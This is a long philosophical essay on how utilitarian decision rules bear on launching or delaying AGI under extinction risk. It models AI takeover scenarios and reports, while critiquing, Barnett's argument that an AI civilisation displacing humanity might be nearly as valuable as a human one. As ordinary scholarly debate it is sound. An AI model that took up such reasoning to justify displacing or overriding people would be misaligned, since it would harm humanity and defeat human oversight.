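Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. No published survey seems to have asked what risk of human extinction people would accept for immortality. The closest evidence is in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), which reports that half of 933 Australians would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

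The survey doesn't refute Decker, because twenty years is much less than immortality and a catastrophe need not kill everyone. "Some risk" could also mean one in a million, which far more people might accept. But his argument is meant to justify "a substantial risk of human extinction", and it is hard to see how people who refuse a 1% risk of something milder could all agree to that.

The answers also suggest that people don't simply maximise their own expected years of life. By Bostrom's arithmetic, someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 33% risk of death to gain another 20. Half of these Australians rejected a 1% risk of catastrophe, even when the benefits included a solution to climate change. They may have been thinking of their children, doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or just disliked gambling with disaster. The result gives some support to Häggström's suspicion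 that most people would refuse a similar trade even for a far longer life.

Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Someone who expected AGI to bring very long lives, and cared only about living to enjoy them, should reject both delays. Without a delay, that person would have a 95% chance of benefiting. At the average death rate, a ten-year delay would lower that chance to about 78%, and a 50-year delay would lower it to less than 30%. However, Noetel doesn't mention any promise of very long lives in the question about delay, so respondents may not have thought they were giving them up.

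Decker's comparison with everyday risks doesn't solve this problem. People do risk death for small pleasures, as he says, but a motorcyclist accepts that risk only for herself, and everyone else lives on if she dies. In a negotiation among everyone alive, people who oppose launching AGI have as much standing as people who want to launch it. Decker would need to explain what the supporters could offer the opponents, given that nobody can opt out of extinction.

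American polls from September 2026 asked about policy rather than how much risk is acceptable. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in which 48% favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Slowing development without stopping it is closer to building AGI later than to either option Decker compares.

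## Arguments about AI successors and about futures worse than extinction

Every calculation so far has given a failed launch a value of zero. For a total utilitarian, that value is wrong if AI successors go on to have good lives.

### A third outcome

To include AI successors, let q be the chance that AI displaces humanity, either by killing people or by taking control from them, and builds a civilisation worth a times V1. p now covers only launches that kill everyone and leave nothing of value, and V1 is the value of a future in which people stay in charge. Building AGI is worth

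(1 − p − q) × V1 + q × a × V1

Suppose q is 20%, there is no other launch risk, and humanity has a 90% chance of reaching the same future without AGI. As a share of V1, building is then worth 0.8 + 0.2 × a, and never building is worth 0.9.

| Value of a | The AI civilisation | Building | Never building | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As good as the human one | 1.0 | 0.9 | Build |
| 0.5 | Half as good | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
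| 0 | Worth nothing, perhaps because the AIs feel nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 | Never build |
| −0.5 | Half as bad as the human one would be good | 0.7 | 0.9 | Never build |

The same comparison works with the break-even risk p*, as long as the launch risk becomes

p + q × (1 − a)

If *a* is 0, each percentage point of takeover risk counts as one point of extinction risk. If *a* is 0.5, it counts as half a point, and if *a* is −0.5, it counts as 1.5 points. If *a* were above 1, a higher chance of takeover would be a reason to launch.

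Someone unsure about *a* can use its expected value. If the AI civilisation were equally likely to be as good as the human one or worth nothing, that expected value would be 0.5.

If people would never leave Earth without AGI, V0 is close to zero, and the choice between building AGI and never building it hardly depends on a. With q at 20%, building is better unless a is below −4.

### Barnett's case against the usual argument for delay

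Matthew Barnett, who questioned whether human values would survive a very long delay, thinks *a* could easily be close to 1. He concludes that the usual case for delaying AI, which weighs the small loss from delay against the loss of all future generations, is less utilitarian than it looks.

The argument works for an asteroid strike that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to build a civilisation. But Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that AIs that displaced humanity would probably go on to settle the cosmos. Utilitarians give equal weight to equal well-being, whatever species or material it occurs in, so for them the loss from a takeover is only the difference in value between a human civilisation and an AI one. Barnett sees no strong reason to expect the human one to be better.

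He suspects that many people who favour delay really want to preserve the human species for its own sake. Someone with that preference would accept a 100-year delay to a cure for ageing, and billions of early deaths, to cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. He still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but not far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades, which they already face.

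Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay by arguing that the AIs would lack consciousness or create immense suffering. He objects that people who favour delay seldom make that argument or offer evidence for it. This is a fair criticism of how they argue, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The calculation needs some value for a, and assuming 1 without evidence is no better than assuming 0.

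### What successors might be worth

Barnett argues, partly from evolution, that the successors would be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it is probably not a rare accident. Like Greaves and MacAskill, Barnett thinks that leading theories of consciousness allow for conscious machines.

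Octopuses provide limited evidence about whether AIs would be conscious. Barnett cites the views of his Twitter followers to show how many people think octopuses are conscious. Octopuses and humans also both evolved as animals with bodies to protect, which may be why they feel pain. Barnett expects AIs trained to act in the physical world to come under similar pressure, but nobody has shown that such training produces experiences.

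Moderate doubt about whether the successors would be conscious wouldn't defeat his argument. If they had a 70% chance of being conscious, and would be as well off as people if they were, *a* would be 0.7. The launch risk in the example would then be 20% × 0.3, or 6%, and building would still be better than never building.

AI successors might be conscious and still do little for anyone's well-being. Barnett quotes Paul Christiano's objection that people who feel warmly towards AI descendants think of them as children, though a corporation is just as good a comparison. Christiano imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

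Barnett replies that pursuing a strange goal can still be enjoyable. A person may get satisfaction from a luxury watch, and an AI might get as much from making paperclips. He also thinks human control sets a low standard, because few people are total utilitarians and most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. When people bring other conscious creatures into existence, it is often for some further purpose, such as eating them. AIs that learned from human writing would probably pick up human moral concepts, so they might promote well-being at least as much as people do.

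This comparison depends on how much more well-being a civilisation produces when it is trying to. Suppose, for illustration, that deliberately creating the best possible lives yields 1,000 times as much well-being per unit of energy as ordinary economic activity. If people devoted 1% of their energy to it, that 1% would produce about ten times as much well-being as the other 99%. AIs that devoted no energy to it would produce only about an eleventh as much as people, so *a* would be 0.09. But if the AIs had a 10% chance of devoting 10% of their energy to it, and otherwise devoted none, they would do as well as people on average, and *a* would be 1.

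A small group with the right motives could therefore matter more than what most people or most AIs want. Some people already want to create happy lives for their own sake, and nobody knows whether any AI ever will. Human concern for others also seems to come partly from empathy, which an AI could understand without feeling. These are good reasons to put a below 1, but they don't establish how far below.

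The successors might also create suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) that a misaligned AI would probably settle space and might create vast numbers of digital minds as tools, without caring how they felt. Nobody knows whether such minds would be happy or miserable by default. They needn't be like animals, in which evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a moment but can't gain nearly as much so quickly.

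### How long to wait if successors have value

Barnett's argument weakens the case for never building AGI more than it weakens the case for waiting. The table uses the figures from Binder's example: a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. The chance of an AI takeover starts at 20%.

| Value of a | Best wait before launching |
|---|---|
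| −0.5 | 34 years |
| 0 | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 7 years |
| 1 | None |

Even if an AI civilisation would be half as good as a human one, the best wait is still 23 years. Launching immediately is justified only if the AI civilisation would be more than about 95% as good. A utilitarian who thinks that AIs matter as much as people, but is unsure how well the AIs' lives would go, should therefore usually still wait.

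Waiting could also make the successors' civilisation better. Suppose that ten years of research left the chance of takeover at 20% but raised a from 0.5 to 0.6, because developers learned which systems have experiences and what makes those experiences good. Launching now would be worth 0.9 × V1. Launching in ten years would be worth 0.99 × 0.92 × V1, or about 0.91 × V1, where the factor of 0.99 allows for the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime. Someone who shares Barnett's concern for AIs would then have a reason to delay that doesn't depend on preserving the human species. It is unknown whether researchers could learn this much in ten years.

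### Whether a future with people in charge would be good

The calculation also assumes that V1 is positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz tested this assumption by imagining humanity spreading through space much as it is now. For every person alive, there are roughly 13 farmed fish, three or four farmed land animals, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most farmed land animals probably have bad lives, and many wild animals die in pain soon after birth.

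The future came out positive when they weighted each creature in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person by the first method and a thousandth by the second, so the second gives far more weight to small wild animals.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore rely more on what future agents are likely to want. Those agents might value what we would value after careful reflection, or things we would consider neutral. They are much less likely to want exactly what we would consider bad. If they are powerful enough to get what they want, they should create more good than harm.

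Harm can also happen without anyone wanting it. Animals suffer on factory farms because people like cheap meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this problem, but they expect the minds that future agents deliberately make happy to outweigh the ones that suffer as a side effect. They conclude that settling space would be good on most views that value well-being, though not on views that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

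Some people argue that humanity should survive even if nobody knows whether its future would be good, since later generations could decide against settling space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little, because agents wise enough to hold back would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, and cruel or indifferent agents wouldn't hold back. In one of their models, the value of the future most likely lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option adds only 0.07.

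They conclude in their article that preventing human extinction is "robustly positive", but the heading of the conclusion limits that claim to causes other than AI. Part of the benefit is that preventing pandemics and wars also prevents smaller disasters and encourages countries to cooperate. They think preventing a fatal AI takeover is probably good too, even on a pessimistic view of humanity, because the AI would otherwise settle space itself, probably with worse results. In the terms used here, they expect V1 to be positive and a to be below 1.

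### Anthis's doubts

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), the sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, lists arguments for and against expecting human expansion to be good, gives each a weight, and combines the weights in several ways. About 30% of the totals are highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive, and almost none are highly positive. These percentages show how often different ways of adding up rough judgements give each result, not the probability that the future will be bad, and Anthis tells readers to treat them with great caution.

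Anthis accepts that humanity has made progress against violence, disease and poverty, but points out that most of it has helped humans, and that people built factory farms over the same period. Most minds in the far future might be small, strange and without political power, and people have so far shown very little concern for such minds. Rivals might also threaten to create suffering in order to extract concessions from each other. On the other hand, people generally want good things more than bad ones, and beings who can protect their own interests tend to do so.

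Anthis thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz left out many of these considerations. He calls the argument for keeping options open circular, because it relies on our descendants choosing well, which is what pessimists doubt. He adds that a civilisation spread across the stars by self-copying probes would have no easy way to switch itself off.

Neither side has measured anything that settles the question. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have the better argument about intentions, since hardly anyone wants a universe full of misery. But people already cause suffering on a huge scale without wanting to, which gives Anthis the better evidence about side effects. A total utilitarian can reasonably expect V1 to be positive but should include some very bad futures in the average.

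Those bad futures matter most if AGI makes them possible. Suppose a future without AGI would be worth 5 and humanity has a 90% chance of reaching it, so V0 is 4.5. If a successful launch led to a future worth 10, p* would be 55%. If a successful launch instead had an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 10 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth −10, V1 would be 6 and p* would fall to 25%.

### If the average future were bad

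If V1 were negative, the verdict would depend on what would happen without AGI. If people would otherwise stay on Earth and have reasonably good lives, building AGI would be wrong at any launch risk, because even a successful launch would make things worse.

If the same bad future was likely anyway, the calculation has the disturbing result that a higher launch risk favours building AGI, since extinction scores zero and survival scores less than zero. Suppose V1 is −10 and there is a 90% chance of reaching the same future without AGI, so V0 is −9. Building with a launch risk of 5% is worth −9.5, which is worse than never building. With a launch risk of 50%, it is worth −5, which is better than never building.

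This result leaves out the possibility of making the future better. If work done before the launch had an even chance of turning a future worth −10 into one worth 10, the average would rise to zero, and any higher chance would make survival worth having. Anthis similarly wants people who care about the far future to put less effort into preventing extinction and more into improving future lives. He argues that humanity should make sure its future is worth living in before settling the universe.

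### Between ruin and the best possible future

The average matters even if nearly all futures are good, because some may be far better than others. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, challenges a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok, which tells people to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the action and K₀ the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. With the action, they become P₁ and K₁. The total gain is

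(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from making the surviving future better.

In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make civilisation 5% worse for ever by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. The expected change in value is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05), or −0.04. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, even though it makes the expected future worse.

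Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly every future were either almost worthless or close to the best possible. The paper calls this claim Dichotomy and considers three arguments for it:

- **Convergence.** Any reasonably good civilisation might gradually find its way to the best one. But a permanent dictator could learn what was right and not care, or avoid learning it.
- **A limit on value.** A happy society of 100 billion people might already be nearly as good as any future could be. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. If it has none, even a minuscule chance of a universe full of misery could outweigh everything good and make survival bad on average.
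- **The extreme value of the best uses of resources.** If the best uses were over a thousand times better than almost all other likely ones, a future that missed them would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence on this is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people's sense of brightness or loudness rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly.

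*Beyond Existential Risk* adds an objection that applies to all three arguments. Different groups might divide up space, with some using their share very well and others badly. The total value could then be anything from nearly nothing to nearly the maximum, depending on how much each group controlled.

Decisions made now could affect that division for a very long time. An AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it could keep exact copies of itself and check that its goals hadn't changed. Star systems might also be so easy to defend that whoever reached them first would keep them. According to the paper, some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

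### How large the shortfall could be

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by William MacAskill and others, argues that humanity has more to gain from making a surviving future very good than from avoiding doom. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a discussion of the series, uses a 20% existential risk as an illustration, and its author says he expects a surviving future to achieve 10% or less of what it could.

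With those figures, the expected future is worth 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best possible. Removing all the existential risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The ratio falls as existential risk rises, but the second gain is still nine times the first at a risk of 50%, and it remains larger at any risk below 90%.

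These figures compare the sizes of two problems, not how easily either could be reduced. The 10% is a philosophical judgement, and nobody knows how to make every surviving future ideal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is generally easier to prevent a particular disaster this century than to steer civilisation reliably for millions of years. A utilitarian might therefore do more good by removing a tenth of the smaller problem than a thousandth of the larger one.

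### Now or later, when the value of success can change

The earlier condition for waiting didn't depend on V1, because it assumed that a successful launch would be equally good whenever it happened. If delay changes V1 even slightly, that change can have a larger effect than the launch risk.

Suppose the launch risk is 10% and a successful launch today would lead to a future worth 10% of the best possible. Launching now is then worth 9% of the best possible. The table shows what launching in ten years would be worth if the launch risk stayed at 10%, and how low that risk would have to be for waiting to be better. Background risk is again 0.1% a year.

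| Future after a successful launch in ten years | Value of waiting, with launch risk still 10% | Waiting is better if launch risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 11% of the best possible | 9.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| 9% | 8.0% | No risk is low enough |

Waiting would be worthwhile if it improved the future from 10% to 11% of the best possible, even if the launch became considerably more dangerous. If waiting made the future worse by the same amount, even a perfectly safe launch wouldn't make up for the loss.

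Either effect is plausible. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that postponing AGI could give people more time to deliberate before they make permanent decisions about power, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. That deliberation could raise V1 a good deal. But a delay could give a dictator time to consolidate power and then use AGI to keep it.

The way governments enforce a delay matters too. If enforcement left behind an authoritarian system that made the future 5% worse, ten years of research would have to cut the launch risk from 10% to about 4% to justify the delay, rather than to just over 9%. A treaty that ended without leaving such a system behind would avoid that loss, so a utilitarian could reasonably support one kind of pause and oppose another of the same length.

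## Whether expected value is the right rule for this gamble

Two utilitarians could agree on every probability and value in these comparisons and still disagree about building AGI. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that utilitarianism ranks outcomes but doesn't include a rule for choosing when people are unsure what their actions will lead to. Expected value is one such rule, and under it a large enough prize can make up for almost any chance of losing.

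### When a tiny probability decides the verdict

Someone who is almost certain that humans will never settle the galaxy might still allow a one-in-a-billion chance that AGI, and only AGI, could get them there. On Newberry's estimates, a settled Milky Way could hold 10^36 biological lives, and humanity on Earth about 10^14. Even with a 99% launch risk, building AGI is then worth

0.01 × 10^−9 × 10^36 = 10^25 lives

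which is 100 billion times as many as staying on Earth.

The same one-in-a-billion chance can favour waiting. If ten years of research would raise the chance of a successful launch from 1% to 2%, after allowing for background risk, waiting adds 10^25 expected lives. About 600 million people would die in those ten years, and each might have lived another 1,400 years. That loss equals at most nine billion century-long lives, which is trivial next to 10^25.

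*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the usual argument for delay, which also relies on multiplying probability by value. A utilitarian who cites the galaxy's potential value to justify an urgent launch therefore can't dismiss that value as speculative when someone else cites it to justify a delay.

### The case for accepting long shots

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a starker choice. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity would certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and there is a minuscule chance that your donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10^100. Wilkinson calls the general principle fanaticism: for any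 guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doesn't trust their intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also thinks rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse.

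*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

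Every swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about such choices must be one of the following:

- **Reckless:** it prefers the last ticket, or some other tiny chance of an enormous prize, to a sure benefit.
- **Timid:** at some point it refuses a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize.
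- **Non-transitive:** it can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

### What each way out costs

Reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite prize above any finite certainty, which Beckstead and Thomas describe as becoming obsessed with infinity. If AGI had even a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many good lives, V1 would be infinite. If humanity also had some chance of reaching the same future without AGI, V0 would be infinite too, and the break-even risk, p* = 1 − V0/V1, would be undefined.

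A timid theory avoids this but has other odd consequences. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It seems much better if 99 wins in 100 save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999. After 999 more changes, each multiplying the large prize by ten and taking one life from the small one, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this final raffle is no better than the original, even though each change seemed a clear improvement.

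Timid theories can also make a choice depend on events that it can't affect. Wilkinson's example is the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. A total utilitarian counts all the well-being in history, including the unknown amount that people experienced there. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding it to both options gives the long shot a better chance than the safe option of reaching any given total. Almost any sensible rule then ranks the long shot higher. Someone who rejects fanaticism would therefore choose the long shot, while knowing that they would reject it if they learned exactly how well life went in the Indus Valley, whatever the answer was.

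Wilkinson's reply to the philosopher Bradley Monton is less convincing when applied to AGI. Monton argues that people live only once, so they can't count on a long run in which rare wins make up for many losses. Wilkinson answers that countless people make moral decisions, so if all of them maximise expected value, even long shots will eventually succeed often enough to make up for the losses. But launching AGI is one decision for everybody, and if it kills everyone, there are no later bets to make up the loss.

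There may also be a middle position. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a forum post on a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, his arguments count against rejecting fanaticism but don't show that fanaticism is correct. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should be permissive, so that they can leave some long shots and sure benefits unranked against each other.

### How much of the AGI question depends on long shots

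If humanity has a 90% chance of settling the galaxy without AGI and the launch risk is 10%, neither option is a long shot. Fanaticism matters mainly to people who expect humanity to stay on Earth without AGI, because their p* is close to 100% and they should therefore accept even a tiny chance of surviving the launch.

One way to avoid that verdict is to put a limit on value. If a settled galaxy could count for at most three times as much as a good future on Earth, p* in the Earth-bound case would fall from 99.9999% to 67%. If there were a 90% chance of settlement without AGI, p* would stay at 10%, because the limit would apply equally to a galaxy settled with or without AGI.

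Total utilitarians can't put an upper limit on value, since each additional happy life adds as much as the last. But Mogensen points out that, under the standard theory of rational choice, people should maximise expected utility rather than expected well-being. Utility measures how strongly they prefer an outcome, and it may level off as well-being grows.

For gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the theory even require utility to have a limit. If utility had no limit, a person could value a gamble more than any prize it might pay. For example, suppose a gamble pays 2 units of value with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite although every prize is finite. A utilitarian therefore can't defend expected value just by saying that rationality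 requires it.

Another option is to ignore very unlikely outcomes. A cutoff of one in a million would remove the one-in-a-billion chance of settling the galaxy. But a 10% launch risk is the sum of many particular disasters, each with its own cause and date, and each might be less likely than one in a million. The rule would then ignore the whole 10%. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, though they think even this version is implausibly timid.

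### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

A utilitarian might object to gambling with humanity's survival even when the chance of success is high. The best-known theory that allows this kind of caution is risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Pettigrew explains it with the example of a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable.

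Buchak's rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. If the worst outcome is worth w and a better one, worth b, has probability s, the option is worth

w + r(s) × (b − w)

The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. If r(s) is s, the rule is expected value. If r(s) is s², an even chance gets a weight of 0.25, and Sheila's gamble is worth 25 birds.

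Now apply the rule to AGI. Suppose that humanity is certain of a future worth half of V1 if it never builds AGI, and that it has a 70% chance of surviving the launch. As shares of V1, the values are

- by expected value: 0.7 for building and 0.5 for never building
- with the probability squared: 0.7² = 0.49 for building and 0.5 for never building

Squaring the probability reverses the verdict, although only just. With an exponent of 1.9 instead of 2, building would still be slightly better.

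For any exponent k, the break-even risk is 1 − (V0/V1)^(1/k), as long as V0 is certain.

| Certain value without AGI, as a share of V1 | p* by expected value | p* with exponent 1.5 | p* with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 78% | 68% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

As Beckstead and Thomas point out, weighting risk the way Buchak's theory does doesn't prevent recklessness, because a large enough prize can still make up for any fixed reduction in its weight. In the last row, a cautious utilitarian who thinks that humans would stay on Earth without AGI should still accept a 99% chance of extinction.

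The table also depends heavily on V0 being certain. Suppose instead that V0 is half of V1 because humanity has a 50% chance of reaching the same future without AGI and will otherwise die out. Squaring the probabilities then gives 0.49 for building and 0.25 for never building, so even a cautious utilitarian should build. When both options lead either to the same good future or to extinction, a utilitarian should choose the one with the better chance of the good future, whatever their attitude to risk. For the same reason, risk aversion doesn't change the condition for waiting.

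### Whose attitude to risk should count

Someone who launches AGI takes a risk on behalf of everyone else. Buchak thinks that when we don't know how other people feel about risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. Pettigrew thinks this is too strong, but agrees that cautious people should get extra weight when they might be harmed. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If she falls, they all fall. Five would want to continue and three would want to go down, and he thinks she should lead them back down.

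Mogensen reports that Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution at roughly the point where a person cares five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. With that exponent, if V0 is certain and worth half of V1, p* is about 24%.

Mogensen doubts that this principle can guide decisions about the far future. Respecting each person's attitude to risk means working out how good the gamble is for that person. This can't be done for someone who will exist only if the gamble succeeds, because they have no level of well-being in the outcomes where they never live. The objection doesn't apply to people alive today. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits. A developer who takes the climbers' case seriously should give these respondents' reluctance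 some weight.

A utilitarian may also be unsure which decision rule is right. Mogensen discusses averaging over the rules according to one's confidence in each. Someone who is 80% confident in expected value and 20% confident in squaring would weight a 70% chance at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.66, so building is still better than a certain outcome worth 0.5. Building would be worse only if they were more than 95% confident in squaring. Mogensen notes that such averaging always leads to some caution, because he knows of nobody who thinks people should be risk-seeking on behalf of future generations.

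### When caution favours extinction

If the future might be terrible, extinction is no longer the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew uses a model of four futures, each valued in years of extremely happy life, to show how this can matter. His numbers are illustrative.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10^11 |
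| Extinct within a century | 1 in 100 | 10^4 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

The long, happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so expected value strongly favours survival. With an exponent of 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 0.3 in ten million and the weight on the miserable one rises to 1.5 in ten million, almost five times as much. Pettigrew concludes that a moderately cautious utilitarian with these beliefs should give money to a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity rather than one that tries to prevent extinction.

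He remains agnostic about how to respond. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the utilitarian premises, but one could also reject the decision rule. The result depends on a miserable future with a probability of one in ten million, so a person who adopts Buchak's rule to limit the influence of tiny probabilities may end up choosing on the basis of the worst improbable outcome. The result also depends on how good the happy future is. If art, science and other achievements made that future a few times better than its pleasures alone, the rule with an exponent of 1.5 would no longer favour extinction.

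Mogensen objects that the model treats human extinction as a safe outcome. Animals would still exist, and their lives could be good or bad. If AI caused the extinction, it might then create a civilisation whose values are harder to predict than ours. This matters for AGI because a failed launch could itself bring about the miserable future.

He also points out that the cautious verdict depends on how well things are going elsewhere in the universe. He assigns a 20% chance to the rest of the universe containing 10^25 units of value, a 20% chance to it containing −10^25, and a 60% chance to it containing none. With these very crude guesses, even an extremely cautious person, with an exponent as high as 21, prefers human survival.

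The same thing can happen in the choice between a certain 0.5 and a 70% chance of 1. If the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth nothing or ten times V1, squaring the probabilities gives a total of 3.0 for never building and about 3.1 for building, so the cautious utilitarian again prefers building AGI. However, this reversal relies on letting distant events influence a decision that doesn't affect them, which is what Wilkinson, like Beckstead and Thomas, finds so strange about timid theories. People who share their reaction should see it as a further reason to doubt risk-weighting.

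### When the evidence supports no single probability

All these rules need definite probabilities. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's remote effects. In simple cases, the unknown effects are as likely to favour one option as the other. Crossing the road now instead of a minute later might change who is born in 200 years, but we have no reason to expect either choice to produce better people, so we can ignore the effect. In complex cases, we have reasons to expect each option to turn out better and no clear way to weigh them.

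Delaying AGI could lead to wiser decisions or to a dictatorship, and nobody has a good method for combining these reasons for and against delay into a single number.

One response is to use every set of probabilities that the evidence reasonably allows. Suppose the launch risk could be anywhere from 0.4% to 50%, and humanity's chance of settling the galaxy without AGI could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Building is worth between 0.5 and 0.996 of a settled galaxy, and never building is worth between 0.2 and 0.9, so some of these probabilities favour building and others don't.

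Wilkinson notes that theorists disagree about what follows in cases like this. Some accept "liberal" rules, which make the person indifferent between the options, while others accept "conservative" rules, which leave the ranking of the options indeterminate. Mogensen's earlier paper, *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), uses a rule called maximality, which permits any option unless another has a higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. In the example, maximality permits either building AGI or never building it.

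A 1% improvement to the future with AGI would leave the ranges overlapping and both options permissible, whereas in an ordinary tie it would make building AGI the better option. Having both options permissible would be awkward in a world with several AI companies, because whichever developer most wanted to launch could do so without breaking the rule.

The alternative is to insist that a rational person must settle on one set of probabilities, however rough. Mogensen's later paper on human survival makes that assumption, and so do all the calculations here that average over uncertain launch risks. This approach always produces an answer, but the answer may depend on a guess that someone else could reasonably make differently.

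Even when probabilities are imprecise, one option can be better across the whole range. Suppose that the launch risk is between 5% and 50%, that a year of research would remove between 3% and 10% of that risk, and that background risk is at most 0.1% a year. The research then lowers the launch risk by at least 0.15 percentage points, while the background risk reduces the chance of a successful future by less than 0.1 points, so waiting a year is better on every set of probabilities in those ranges. But if the delay could also make a successful future 1% better or 1% worse, waiting is better on some sets of probabilities and worse on others.

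### What "can't categorically say anything" could mean

Decker's remark that a utilitarian "can't categorically say anything at all" could mean that the verdict depends on the parameters, that we don't know the parameters' values, or that there is no fact about which values we should use.

His argument supports the claim that the verdict varies, since he makes the remark just after listing the parameters that the decision depends on.

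Decker later says he thinks the right answer for everyone who might ever live is unknowable, because he can answer every awful vision of the future with "an equal and opposite vision of goodness". But if the visions are equal and opposite, and equally likely, they cancel out in an expected-value calculation. The decision then depends on whatever we have evidence about, as it does in Greaves's simple cases. To show that a utilitarian is stuck, Decker would need reasons that don't cancel and that nobody can weigh. Even then, not knowing whether AGI would kill everyone doesn't prevent us from using expected value, because the rule is meant for decisions whose outcomes are uncertain.

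His essay doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter, and calling an answer unknowable even suggests that there is one. The stronger claim, that no such fact exists, would need an argument that the evidence doesn't justify any particular probabilities. Philosophers writing about cluelessness try to give that argument.

Utilitarians can endorse conditional rules on all three readings. Those who accept expected value can say that building AGI is better than never building it whenever the launch risk is below p*, without knowing either number. Those who square probabilities need a lower limit on launch risk when V0 is certain. If the evidence supports only ranges for the launch risk and the limit, utilitarians can still apply the rule when the two ranges don't overlap.

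Expected value, limited utility and risk-weighting agree when two options can lead only to the same good future or to extinction. All three favour the option with the higher chance of the good future. A utilitarian who is confident that waiting would raise that chance should therefore wait, whichever of the three is right.
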